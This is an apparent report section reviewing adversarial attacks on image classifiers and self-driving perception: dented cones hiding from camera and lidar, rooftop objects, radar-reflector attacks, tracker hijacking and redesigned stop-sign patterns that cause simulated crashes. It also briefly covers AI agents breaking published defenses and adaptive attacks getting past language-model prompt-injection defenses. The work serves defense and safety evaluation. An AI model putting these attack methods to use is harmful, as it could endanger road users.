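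A fourth defense, by Hu and colleagues, is a direct test of whether a designer can make attacks on two layers incompatible. It rejects an image if random noise easily changes the label, or if a deliberate attack would need too many steps to change it. An attacker therefore needs an image that is stable under noise but close to the classifier's boundary. Hu and colleagues expected these requirements to conflict, which would have made k, the share of doubly vulnerable scenes in which one attack beats both layers, very small. But an image can meet both, since random noise rarely moves it toward a nearby boundary. Tramèr and colleagues made an adversarial image that the classifier mislabeled with high confidence. They then searched between that image and the original, halving the interval each time, until they found an image that passed both checks. The classifier's accuracy on CIFAR10 fell to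 0%, and the detector caught none of the attacks.

One defense held up better than the rest. Yin and colleagues used adversarial examples to train a separate detector for each of the ten labels. At a setting that rejected 5% of ordinary images, the better of its two versions fell from 55% accuracy to 37%, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that a stronger attack would take it much lower. A single network trained on adversarial examples in the standard way still does better than 37%. The detectors probably owed much of their resistance to their adversarial training, which had made each one harder to fool.

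Philippon and Gagné (2023), while designing a defense, likewise found in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* that most combinations of networks remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. But they also found that error-correcting codes make a group of networks more robust than an ordinary group if the architecture is right, and that training on adversarial examples increases robustness further. Nasr and colleagues (2025) also used adaptive attacks on language models, getting past twelve defenses against harmful or hijacked prompts. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* cites that result as a reason to distrust fixed tests.

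### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defense that builds an ensemble within a single network. The network takes in copies of an image at several resolutions, with random noise added, and classifies them at many of its inner layers. A rule called CrossMax combines these classifications by using, for each label, one of the higher scores but not the highest, so that a single fooled layer can't decide the outcome.

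There was good reason to take the defense seriously, because it did well against AutoAttack, a widely used package of standard attacks. It also resembled earlier robust networks in that attacks on it produced changes people could recognize, such as cat-like features when the target label was "cat".

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, suspected that the noise and the CrossMax rule were misleading the gradient search. To check, they changed the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack from the original evaluation found only 60% of these examples. They then built a better attack in stages, and nearly every stage lowered the network's accuracy.

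| Attack, with changes of up to 8/255 per color value | Accuracy on CIFAR10 | Accuracy on CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Gradient search with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same search, with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also more steps and a different objective | 11.3% | 13.8% |

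Zhang and colleagues caused the biggest drop in accuracy on CIFAR10 by first attacking a version of the defense that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, the step meant to make the ensemble robust. They then used the images that fooled this version against the real defense. CrossMax had made such images hard to find, but it gave much less protection against them once they were found.

The first version of this re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the attack had exceeded the limit on how much it could change an image. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and measured the change in each round from the previous round's result instead of from the original image. The changes could therefore add up to 160/255, which is twenty times the limit and easily visible.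 Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error and published the corrected figures in the table.

Fort also measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR100 for a stronger version of the defense, under attacks that stayed within the limit, but calls that number preliminary. Fort adds that some successful attacks also change what people see. A lecture audience that was shown an altered image of a house and asked to choose from a short list of labels mostly chose "road", as the network had. If that happens often, some of the remaining errors are on images that have become ambiguous to people too, but two images are too few to show how often it happens. On either set of numbers, the defense keeps some robustness, but far less than the first tests suggested.

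### Attacks that need no expert

All of these attacks required specialists who studied one defense at a time. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could do the same work unaided. They collected 51 working implementations of published defenses and added 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent gets the code and 1,000 images, and must return the images altered by no more than a set amount. It breaks a defense if it cuts accuracy to less than half the accuracy on the unaltered images, a lower bar than the near-total failures Tramèr and colleagues often achieved.

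In the later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the agents together broke 87% of the simplified defenses and 37% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, broke 30% of the real ones by itself. Much more capable models have appeared since, so current models could probably break at least these shares.

In the first version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defenses to run in the required form, obtained gradients for 22 and finished with a working many-step attack on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, but this was because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in it, so those defenses may be no more robust than the others. Carlini and colleagues note that some of the defenses already had published attacks that the models might have seen in training, although giving an agent the relevant attack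 paper didn't improve its results much.

For vehicles, the main consequence is that expertise is no longer one of the expensive parts of an attack. Analysts could once fairly rate an attack as less feasible because few people knew how to carry it out. In the first version of the benchmark, an agent's attempt on one defense cost between about 50 cents and 4 dollars, although the agents had the source code, which someone attacking a commercial car may lack.

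## Can one attack defeat several sensors at once?

The combined defenses for image classifiers all worked from the same picture, so one altered picture could defeat every part of them. A camera and a lidar measure different things, so a car with both should be harder to fool. The usual argument is that fusion keeps the car safe as long as the attacker leaves at least one sensor alone, because the software can then rely on that one. In *Navigating Threats*, a survey of physical attacks on lidar, Guesmi and Shafique (2024) likewise write that fusion's core assumption is that at least one sensor will provide reliable information under most conditions.

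An attacker may be able to defeat a system with several sensors in two ways. A single object may corrupt what every sensor records. Corrupting one sensor is also enough if the fusion step cannot use the data from the sensor that is still correct.

### One shape, two sensors

Cao and colleagues designed their dented cone to test the assumption directly. Until then, nobody had shown that the lasers used against lidars could also fool a camera network, and an attacker who combined lasers with stickers would have to synchronize them. A dent needs no synchronization because it both moves the surface that the lidar measures and changes the light that the camera records. Choosing sensors that work on different physical principles doesn't remove this shared dependence on shape. Ordinary damage to a cone also changes both recordings, but an attacker searches specifically for a shape that pushes both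 networks toward the same mistake.

The test used networks from the open-source systems Apollo and Autoware.AI, which both use late fusion with fixed rules. Each of two lidar networks was paired with each of two camera networks, making four pairs. The objects were a traffic cone, a bench and a ride-on toy car, each placed in 100 scenes from KITTI, a public dataset of recorded drives. The software detected the unaltered object in every scene. An attack counted as a success only if both networks missed the altered object, so the results hold for any rule that combines the two lists of objects.

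The cone and the bench succeeded in all 100 scenes against every pair Cao and colleagues tested. The toy car succeeded in 91% to 97%, depending on the pair. The dents were at most a few centimeters deep, and 105 people in an online survey found the altered cone about as innocent-looking as an ordinary one. The cone still succeeded in 93% of scenes when Cao and colleagues halved the permitted change to its surface, and in 76% when they cut the limit to a quarter.

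Random dents of a similar size got past both networks in 8% of scenes. A search with the same goal that didn't use gradients reached 9%, even after trying twice as many shapes. A tester who damaged cones at random would therefore have concluded that the two sensors together detect the cone in more than 90% of scenes, even though the gradient-based attack worked in every scene.

In the cone example, multiplying the two networks' failure rates gives the wrong answer only if the rates come from undamaged or randomly damaged cones, where they are much smaller than under attack. The joint success rate J can't exceed either network's vulnerability rate, so if J is 100%, both vulnerability rates must be 100% too. Their product is 1 × 1 = 1, which equals J, so the dependence ratio c for these scenes is 1.

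In tests with the toy car, Cao and colleagues found that an object designed for one pair of networks also defeated another pair about 75% of the time. They used two networks of each kind, so two-thirds of the possible transfers change only one network in the pair. The 75% figure therefore probably overstates how well an attack would transfer to an entirely different car.

### From recorded frames to a moving car

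All of these figures come from objects digitally inserted into recorded data. Cao and colleagues then tested whether the attack works in the physical world and whether it causes a crash, but they had to test the two separately.

| Kind of evidence | Object | Sensors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, recorded scenes | Cone, bench, toy car | Camera and lidar | Both networks miss it in 91–100% of scenes |
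| Physical, full size | 75 cm cube | Lidar only | Missed in 107 of 108 frames |
| Physical, miniature | Small cone on a model road | Camera and lidar | Both miss it at 18 of 20 positions |
| Simulated drive | Cone | Simulated camera and lidar | 100 collisions in 100 runs |

The full-size test is the weakest evidence for the cone attack. Cao and colleagues had a test vehicle only early in the project, and their results from it cover only the lidar. They tested a cube rather than a cone, against an older Apollo network that also missed an ordinary cube of the same size in 15 of 99 frames. The difference between that 15% miss rate and the 99% rate for the altered cube is still far too large to be chance, and it shows that a real lidar captures the altered shape accurately enough for the attack to work.

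The miniature test used a real camera and a real lidar. The software detected an ordinary cone at 19 of the 20 positions and the altered one at 2. With a second lidar network and the same camera network, it missed the altered cone at 17 positions, but it also missed the ordinary cone at 4. Because there were only 20 positions, the 18 misses with the first pair of networks are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. All the positions corresponded to a cone 3 to 3.5 meters from the car, which is too close to stop at 25 mph (40 km/h), given the 7-meter braking distance used in the digital tests. The miniature test therefore doesn't show that the cone stays hidden while the car can still stop.

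The evidence for this is digital and simulated. An altered cone designed for varying positions evaded both networks more than 95% of the time, on average, at distances from 5 to 35 meters. In the simulator, Apollo drove toward the cone at 30 km/h, and neither network detected it in any frame. The car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs, but stopped in front of an ordinary cone in all 100 comparison runs. The runs all used one cone on a single-lane road and differed only slightly in timing and path, so they show that the crash is reliable in this scene, but not how many other roads it could happen on.

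Cao and colleagues never drove a real car equipped with both sensors toward the cone, because of cost and safety. A skeptic can fairly object to the 100% figure on the grounds that errors at each step would add up on a real road. But the attack would have to be far less effective before the second sensor provided the protection expected from multiplying the two sensors' failure rates.

They also tried four filters of a kind used to protect image classifiers. The best one, a smoothing filter, lowered the cone's success rate to 66% without hurting detection of ordinary cones. That is a static result, because the attack wasn't designed to get past the filter. An attacker who designed for it could probably reverse some of the drop.

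### Objects on the roof

Many other detectors merge the two sensors' data inside one network. Tu, Li and colleagues (*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, 2021) and Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (*Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, 2021) attacked such detectors with an object on a car's roof that hides the car from other vehicles. In both studies, the attacker could choose the object's shape, which affects both sensors, and its colors, which affect the camera. The same object had to work on every car in a dataset, which is harder than finding a new object for each scene, as Cao and colleagues did. The success rates are therefore lower limits on what an attacker could achieve.

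Tu and colleagues tested one fused network, MMF, on KITTI and on XENITH, a larger set of recordings from North American cities. Abdelfattah and colleagues compared a fused network, EPNet, with a *cascaded* one, Frustum-PointNet. In a cascaded design, a camera network first marks image regions that may contain a car, and a second network examines only the lidar points in those regions. The table gives the share of previously detected cars that no longer counted as detected.

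| Target of the attack | MMF, KITTI | MMF, XENITH | EPNet (fused) | Frustum-PointNet (cascaded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random or plain object) | 5.7% | 5.1% | 5.5% | 24.4% |
| Lidar only | 8.0% | 9.5% | 5.9% | 34.2% |
| Camera only | 26.1% | 42.8% | 48.6% | 42.8% |
| Both | 32.8% | 43.2% | 63.2% | 55.6% |

Both studies counted a car as detected only if the predicted box overlapped the true one by at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the "hidden" cars therefore still had a box, but in the wrong place or of the wrong size, and a following vehicle might well have braked for it. This matters most for the cascaded network, where even a plain gray ball on the roof made almost a quarter of the cars count as undetected. Both studies tested their attacks only on recorded data, without a physical object.

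The cascaded network has two sensors but doesn't have the redundancy that multiplication requires. Let p_C and p_L be the probabilities that an attack defeats the camera stage and the lidar stage. If either stage could save the car by itself, the system would miss the object with probability

c · p_C · p_L

In a cascade, one failed stage is enough, and the probability is

p_C + p_L − c · p_C · p_L

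With the measured rates of 42.8% and 34.2% and c = 1, the first formula gives 15% and the second gives 62%. The attack on both sensors hid 55.6% of the cars. Adding a sensor in this way gives the attacker another target, and the lidar can't make up for a camera mistake because the software never uses the lidar points outside the marked regions.

The fused networks have a less obvious version of the same problem. Tu and colleagues found that attacks on a detector that used lidar alone hid 32% of cars on KITTI and 24% on XENITH. When the detector also used a camera, attacks on only the lidar hid between 8% and 10% of cars, but attacks on both sensors hid 33% on KITTI and 43% on XENITH. Against an attacker who targeted both sensors, adding the camera brought no improvement on KITTI and made the detector more vulnerable on XENITH.

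That would be impossible if the lidar detector were a separate layer, since J can't exceed the vulnerability rate of any layer. This isn't a strict proof, because the lidar figures come from one search and the true vulnerability may be higher. But it seems more likely that merging the data left the lidar unable to stop an attack alone.

### Adding radar

Adding a sensor that works on a third physical principle might restore some protection. Cao and colleagues suggest radar as a possible defense, but warn that changing an object's shape can also affect radar readings. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2024), Zhu, Miao and colleagues tested a joint attack on camera, lidar and radar. Earlier radar attacks transmitted false signals, which required such exact timing that some researchers connected the attacker's device to the victim's radar by cable. Zhu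 and colleagues instead used objects that only reflect what reaches them, and a single type of object affected all three sensors.

The attack on the radar exploits its detection threshold, the echo strength below which it doesn't report an object. Engineers can't set this threshold very low because trees, buildings and lamp posts also produce echoes. The attacker can therefore hide a vehicle by weakening its echo enough, without eliminating it. On a real test vehicle, two small objects continuously hid another vehicle from the fusion system. In tests with Apollo, the attack led to potential collisions.

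This is stronger physical evidence than there is for the cone, since it involves a real vehicle and one more sensor. The attack also relies on more knowledge and control. The attacker knows the entire fusion system, has to hold the objects at particular places and angles, and may choose the road, the weather and the vehicle to hide. Someone who wants to cause a single crash can make these choices in practice. But success in a chosen scene shows only that vulnerable scenes exist, and a safety argument also depends on how common they are.

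### When corrupting one sensor is enough

In the fused networks, most of the damage came through the camera. On XENITH, attacking the lidar as well added less than half a percentage point. This suggests that an attacker can often ignore the lidar. *Sensor Adversarial Traits* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2021) confirmed this for a fused network called AVOD, where changing only the pixels of the camera image made 94% of vehicles disappear from the network's detections.

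The attacker needed only the camera, which is surprising because AVOD mostly follows the lidar. Park and colleagues combined the camera image from one scene with the lidar data from another, in 360,000 combinations of 600 scenes, and the network placed 91% of the boxes where the lidar data indicated. An engineer could reasonably, but wrongly, take this as proof that a faulty camera does little harm.

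A simplified model from Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, explains how both can be true. A fused network computes each of its internal values as a weighted sum of a camera value a and a lidar value b:

f = w_C · a + w_L · b

If an attack shifts the camera value by Δ, the sum becomes f + w_C · Δ. The lidar value is still correct, but the later stages of the network receive only the sum and can't separate the two parts. A small camera weight w_C keeps ordinary camera errors small, but an attacker who can choose the size and direction of Δ can search for shifts that the weight fails to suppress. An image from the wrong scene also shifts the values, but in directions that nobody chose.

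Cheng and colleagues tested camera-only attacks on six networks that fuse lidar with several cameras around the car. When they put a printed pattern on the object they wanted to hide, that object's average confidence score fell from 0.73 to 0.16, while detection of other objects hardly changed. In a network without lidar, the score fell from 0.96 to 0.10, so lidar helped a little. Network design mattered more when the pattern lay on the road instead of on the object. Two networks missed many nearby objects, while the other four were practically unaffected.

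The physical part of that study is limited. Cheng and colleagues photographed three pedestrians with and without the pattern and inserted the photographs into 30 recorded frames, whose lidar data came from different people in similar positions. The pattern lowered the average score from 0.67 to 0.22, so it still works after being printed and photographed, but no car recorded the scene with both sensors at once.

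Radar can add just as little protection. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports tests of five networks that combine camera and radar data to detect objects or estimate distances, with one sensor disturbed at a time. Moderate blurring or distortion of the camera image severely degraded the results, whereas disturbing the radar data had much smaller effects. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the networks' heavy dependence on the detailed camera data and to the way they filter the sparse radar readings. If corrupted radar readings barely change the output, correct readings may not change it much either when the camera is wrong. The disturbances were also not optimized against the networks, so a deliberate search would probably do more damage.

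Lidar can be the weak point too. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, added a few dozen false lidar points in line with a real object. A camera image doesn't directly contain distances, so it offers little basis for rejecting points that lie in the right direction but at the wrong distance. The attack compromised all three lidar-only designs and all five fusion models tested, and it required no knowledge of the perception software. Nearly all the other experiments assume an attacker with full knowledge of the networks, so this result answers one of the easier objections to them.

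Better training can strengthen the weak sensor's part of the network. Tu and colleagues retrained MMF on adversarial objects and cut the share of cars that the attack hid on XENITH from 43% to 8%, or to 4% with an added step that suppresses noise in the camera features. Accuracy on ordinary scenes fell by less than one percentage point. They caution that the protection may not extend to other kinds of attack. Park and colleagues had less success with a similar method, and attacks still succeeded 63% of the time. Compressing the image, a filter that needs no retraining, did not help MMF.

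### Does it help to keep the sensors separate?

In late fusion, a false camera value can't corrupt the lidar's list of objects. Whether this stops a camera-only attack depends on how the system resolves disagreements between sensors, as Cheng and colleagues point out. They attribute the success of lidar-only attacks on Apollo to the greater weight it gives lidar results. A car with separate networks can therefore still depend on one sensor if its rule for disagreements nearly always favors that sensor.

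When an alarm flags a disagreement between sensors, the software still has to decide which sensor to rely on. To avoid missing objects, the car can react to anything either sensor detects, if its designer accepts more phantom braking. This rule protects against anyone who can attack only one sensor. It would have stopped the camera-only attacks that worked well on fused networks, provided that the lidar network detects the object on its own.

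It gives no protection against the dented cone. Cao and colleagues counted only scenes in which both networks failed, so the 100% already applies under the most cautious rule. Mobileye's arrangement puts cameras in one channel and lidar and radar in the other, so an attacker would have to defeat both channels in the same scene. Such an attack is conceivable because the objects used by Zhu and colleagues affect all three sensors, but hiding a vehicle from one fusion system doesn't show how often the attack would succeed against two complete, separately developed channels.

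### Current production vehicles

None of these experiments measured a success rate on a current commercial robotaxi. Cao and colleagues came closest to a production test by attacking open-source Apollo versions 2.5 to 5.5. Apollo was already running taxi services in China at the time, though the open-source version may have differed from what those taxis used. Most of the other studies used research networks on public recordings.

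The newer vehicles have some advantages. The cone had to fool one camera and one lidar, whereas Waymo's newest robotaxis have several of each. These sensors record the same dent from different angles, and Cao and colleagues expect this to make a successful shape harder to find. The attacker would also need a copy of the software, or a network similar enough for the attack to transfer. When Tu and colleagues moved their rooftop object from one dataset's version of MMF to the other's, it hid only 13% to 14% of cars, compared with about 5% for a random object. Even a different set of cameras and roads can therefore remove most of the attack's effect.

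Software design is moving away from late fusion. Apollo and Autoware.AI used it, but Waymo now fuses its sensors' readings inside a learned component. Corrupting one sensor has sometimes been enough to defeat designs of this kind. Waymo's system may not have the same weakness, since four of Cheng's six networks resisted the pattern on the road and retraining helped MMF considerably. Still, a 2026 survey of more than 500 papers by Li and colleagues lists the fragility of fusion among the field's overlooked problems. The number of sensors on a particular vehicle is a poor guide to whether one attack can defeat several of them. To find out, a tester would have to corrupt each sensor in turn, and then all of them together, and check whether the complete system still detects the object.

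## Do tracking, planning and emergency braking stop attacks that fool detection?

Tracking, planning and emergency braking stop many attacks designed only to fool the detector, but far fewer of those that also account for the rest of the car. When the detector misses an object, the car may still avoid a crash because the tracker may still be keeping track of the object, the planner may already be slowing the car, and the emergency brake may have its own sensor.

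A *component-level* evaluation measures only how often the detector fails, while a *system-level* evaluation measures results such as collisions and missed stops. System-level evaluation usually requires a *closed-loop* test, which *AD²* (2026) describes as a simulation where the software's decisions immediately affect what happens next. In recorded data, by contrast, the next camera frame is the same whether or not the car brakes.

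System-level evaluations are rare. For *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues started with 9,748 search results and ended with 21 relevant papers, although many of the others were off topic. Shen and colleagues simulated attacks on stop-sign detection in 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, and found that system-level results often contradicted component-level ones.

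### Stop signs that the detector missed and the car obeyed

The best evidence that later layers help comes from Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* They tested three published attacks that use printed patterns to hide stop signs from camera networks, pairing them with four detectors in five combinations. They filmed full-size printed signs from 45 meters down to 4 meters and measured how often each detector found the sign at each distance. Then they simulated a car that detected the sign at those rates and had a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo, and conventional speed and steering controllers.

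The most successful attack had a component-level success rate of 71%, and the average was about 45%. But at 25, 30 and 35 mph, the usual speeds on roads with stop signs, no attack made the simulated car run a stop sign.

Braking distance explains much of this. A car traveling at speed v that brakes with deceleration a needs a distance of

d = v² / 2a

to stop. With hard braking at 6 m/s², that is about 10 meters at 25 mph, 15 meters at 30 mph and 20 meters at 35 mph. The attack has to keep the sign out of the tracker until the car is closer than this. One attack still let the detector find the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 meters, so at 30 mph the tracker had the sign before the car needed to brake.

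The 71% figure also overstates how well the attack worked. It is an average over nine distance ranges, and in the five farthest the detector never found an ordinary sign either. Scored the same way, a sign with no pattern on it would have had a "success rate" of 66%. Much of the drop from 71% to zero therefore comes from how success was counted rather than from the tracker.

The tracker does help with short gaps in detection, because it deletes an object only after R consecutive missed frames. If the detector misses the sign in each frame with probability m, independently of the other frames, the chance that it misses the sign throughout a given run of R frames is mᴿ. With m = 0.9, this is 53% for R = 6 but only 1.5% for R = 40.

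Wang and colleagues' simulation dropped detections at random within each distance range, which assumes that misses are independent from frame to frame. On a real road, successive frames show the same sign in the same light from almost the same angle, so misses probably cluster. Long gaps would then be more common than in the simulation, for the same reason that two sensors fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

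### Designing the attack around the braking distance

In the second half of the study, Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks using a model of the whole car. They focused on distances between the braking point and the farthest point at which the detector normally finds the sign. They also corrected how often the search sampled each apparent size of the sign. Earlier attacks had sampled all sizes equally, but as a car approaches at constant speed, the sign appears small for much longer than it appears large. The time it spends at apparent size s is proportional to 1/s².

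The table gives the share of runs in which the car ran the stop sign, with ten runs per row. It covers only speeds at which the car always stopped for an ordinary sign.

| Detector | Speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
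| YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

With the same tracker, planner and brakes, the two changes to the attack raised violations from 0 to 43 in 60 runs. Within the distances that matter, the detectors' miss rates rose from 27–34% to 57–85%. One change alone produced an average violation rate of 20% and the other 28%, compared with 72% for both together.

The attacks were much less effective at low speed, because a slower car can start braking closer to the sign, where the patterns worked worst. At 25 mph, the attack on YOLO v5 needed an extra adjustment to succeed even once in ten runs. Driving slowly is therefore a defense here, although it isn't a component of the stack.

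The original attacks also succeeded under some conditions. When Wang and colleagues limited the car to gentler braking at 35 mph, one original attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. In their tests of a patterned T-shirt that hides pedestrians from detectors, the original design led to collisions in 47% of runs and the redesigned one in 82%. All of these results come from simulations of a car with one camera, and the attacker had complete knowledge of the detector.

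Tracking and planning failed in 72% of runs against the redesigned attacks, though someone who had read only the first half of the study might have put their failure probability close to zero. Sixty runs without a violation would support an upper limit of about 5%, but only for the particular attacks used in those runs.

In this car, the tracker and planner received information about the sign only from the detector, so multiplying their failure probabilities would again treat one failure as several independent ones. They still make the attacker's task harder, because a brief missed detection is no longer enough. A safety argument can include this benefit by using a vulnerability rate measured for the detector, tracker and planner together.

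### Attacks aimed at the tracker

An attacker can also exploit the tracker's error correction. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) first calculated how hard it is to erase an object by attacking only the detector. At a recommended setting of R = 60, the detector has to miss the object in 60 consecutive frames, or two seconds of video. They concluded that this takes a success rate above 98%, which no published attack had reached. But with the settings in the 2023 stop-sign study, Apollo's tracker deleted an object after only 6 missed frames and Autoware's after 5, so those trackers gave much less protection against missed detections.

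A tracker follows a moving object by estimating its velocity and predicting its position in the next frame. Jia and colleagues' attack makes the detector miss the real object and report a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker registers the shift as sudden movement, so its prediction moves in the wrong direction. When the detector finds the real object again, the object no longer matches the prediction, and the tracker treats it as new.

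On 20 recorded video clips, the attack took two or three altered frames on average. With three altered frames, it succeeded nearly every time, compared with at most about 25% for an attack on detection alone. Success meant that the object lost its track, not that a car crashed. With the recommended settings, the real object is missing for only six frames, or a fifth of a second, after the attack ends. A car at 30 mph travels less than 3 meters in that time. The false track, however, can last for two seconds. Making the tracker remember objects for longer would help it handle gaps in detection, but it would also keep a false track for longer.

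*ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) retested this attack and found success rates of 8% to 25%, depending on the detector, far below those originally reported. Its own version succeeded 90% to 99% of the time in the same comparison. As with the image classifiers, a poor search for attacks had made the system look safer than it was. The attacker needed full knowledge of the detector but not of the tracker, since most trackers work in similar ways.

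Ma and colleagues also printed the pattern and put it on the back of a car, where it worked in 31 of 40 videos. They then fed the resulting false tracks into a simulation of Apollo. In the simulation, 71% of the attacks meant to cause a collision succeeded, as did 91% of those meant to cause a needless emergency stop. This is good evidence that attacks on tracking can affect the whole driving system, though the road test and the simulation were separate, and the attack targeted only camera perception.

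Newer trackers have weaknesses of their own. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) reports attacks on trackers that carry a learned memory of each object from frame to frame. One attack lowered a tracker's combined detection and tracking score from 69.6 to 37.7. It lowered another tracker's score by only about 3 points, but a second attack halved that score. In *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025), the attacker makes the tracker swap two objects' identities by moving in a certain way, without altering any images. *Adversarial Tracking* (2026) shows that altered images can break one track into fragments and create false ones, and calls for track-level evaluation.

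### Commercial cars that remember signs

Most of these experiments used open-source or research software. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested commercial cars. The researchers borrowed or rented four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from leading brands in the United States, and drove them toward altered stop signs and speed limit signs. They used three well-known attacks that had worked across different research networks. They had no access to the cars' software, so they relied on the attacks transferring from research networks to the cars.

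Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed every time and 2 succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. The reported rates also poorly predicted which attacks would work. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, never succeeded, while one with a reported rate of 18.9% fooled one car's stop-sign recognition in all three runs.

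Three of the four cars stored signs in memory by location. The researchers showed a parked car a sign for one second, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove the car past where it had been. These three cars still responded as if the sign were there, and deleted it from memory only after passing that spot. An ordinary tracker would typically have deleted it within about three seconds.

This kind of memory makes it harder to hide a sign but easier to fake one. Suppose a car has n separate chances to recognize a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds at each one with probability f, independently of the others. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed every time, but a fake sign needs to succeed only once:

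P(hide) = fⁿ and P(fake) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a component-level success rate of 50% (f = 0.5) and n = 5, hiding attacks succeed 3% of the time and faking attacks 97%. When Wang and colleagues rescored published hiding attacks to account for memory, the success rates of some fell from between 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the network.

Memory probably doesn't explain why most of the attacks failed on the real cars, though. The one car without memory resisted all six stop-sign attacks, and the car that was fooled by two attacks had it. The simpler explanation is that the attacks were built on public research networks and mostly didn't transfer to the cars.

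The results are therefore static pass rates for these cars. They show that a printed pattern taken from a research paper will usually fail against an unfamiliar car, but they don't measure how often an attack tailored to that car would succeed. Each combination had only three runs, at 5 mph, and a slow approach gives the car more time to recognize the sign.

### Rules that overrule the network

Planning and control software can stop an attack when it uses information that the attacker hasn't changed. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) placed printed patterns in the path of cars driven by three open-source programs in the CARLA simulator. Patterns meant to stop the car worked against all three programs. The car stayed in its lane, however, even when patterns meant to steer it off course fooled the networks.

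In two of the programs, a rule compares the direction of the network's planned path with the direction to the next GPS point on the route. If the two differ greatly, the car steers toward the GPS point. Wong and colleagues replaced the network's output with a constant left turn, and the rule still kept the car in its lane. With the rule switched off, the pattern steered the car out of its lane in one program but failed in the other, probably because of how the steering controller works.

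Replacing the network's output is a stronger test than trying one more pattern, because it shows what happens if the network fails badly. But the attackers knew the network and not the rule. Someone who knew both could try a harder case than a constant left turn, pushing the car off course by slightly less than the amount that triggers the correction. The rule also does nothing about false commands to stop.

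Other protections are side effects of normal engineering. Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo smooths the paths of tracked objects and may not predict the motion of very slow ones. A published attack that relied on prediction errors for a parked car would therefore fail in Apollo, although it worked in a simplified test system.

In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) tested attacks on two small research vehicles that lacked such layers and steered from a single camera at 1 to 2 meters per second. False lane lines from a projector caused large steering errors. For most of the other attacks, the researchers assumed that the attacker had already broken into the vehicle's software. The experiments confirm that perception errors can affect how a vehicle moves. They don't show how often a fuller stack would stop those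 errors, because the vehicles had no second sensor or special defenses.

### Emergency braking with its own data

An emergency brake can protect against a missed object only if it receives correct information about that object. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, measured how much this matters. They simulated a car running OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system, as it approached slower highway traffic at 50 mph. To imitate the effect of printed patterns, they changed the perceived distance to the car ahead, the steering, or both, by amounts taken from earlier attacks. Without safety interventions, every run ended in an accident.

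They then gave the emergency brake either the same corrupted data or correct data from an independent source. For comparison, they simulated a driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds. The table shows the share of accidents prevented by the brake with each data source and by the driver.

| Attack affects | Brake with corrupted data | Brake with independent data | Driver alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the car ahead | 19% | 100% | 40% |
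| Steering | 40% | 41% | 48% |
| Distance and steering | 26% | 42% | 69% |

In the attack on distance, the same emergency brake failed in 81% of runs or in none, depending only on where its data came from. A single failure probability for the brake would hide this difference. In the steering attacks, independent data hardly helped, because braking doesn't keep a car in its lane. Braking prevented some of these accidents only because the car happened to be approaching another vehicle.

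Adding protections didn't always help. Against the combined attack, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but the driver, the emergency brake and limits on acceleration and braking commands together prevented only 50% to 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the brake overriding the driver. Their figures implicate the command limits at least as much, since the driver with those limits and no emergency brake prevented just 38%. In either case, the layers interfered with each other, and multiplying their separate failure rates can't account for that.

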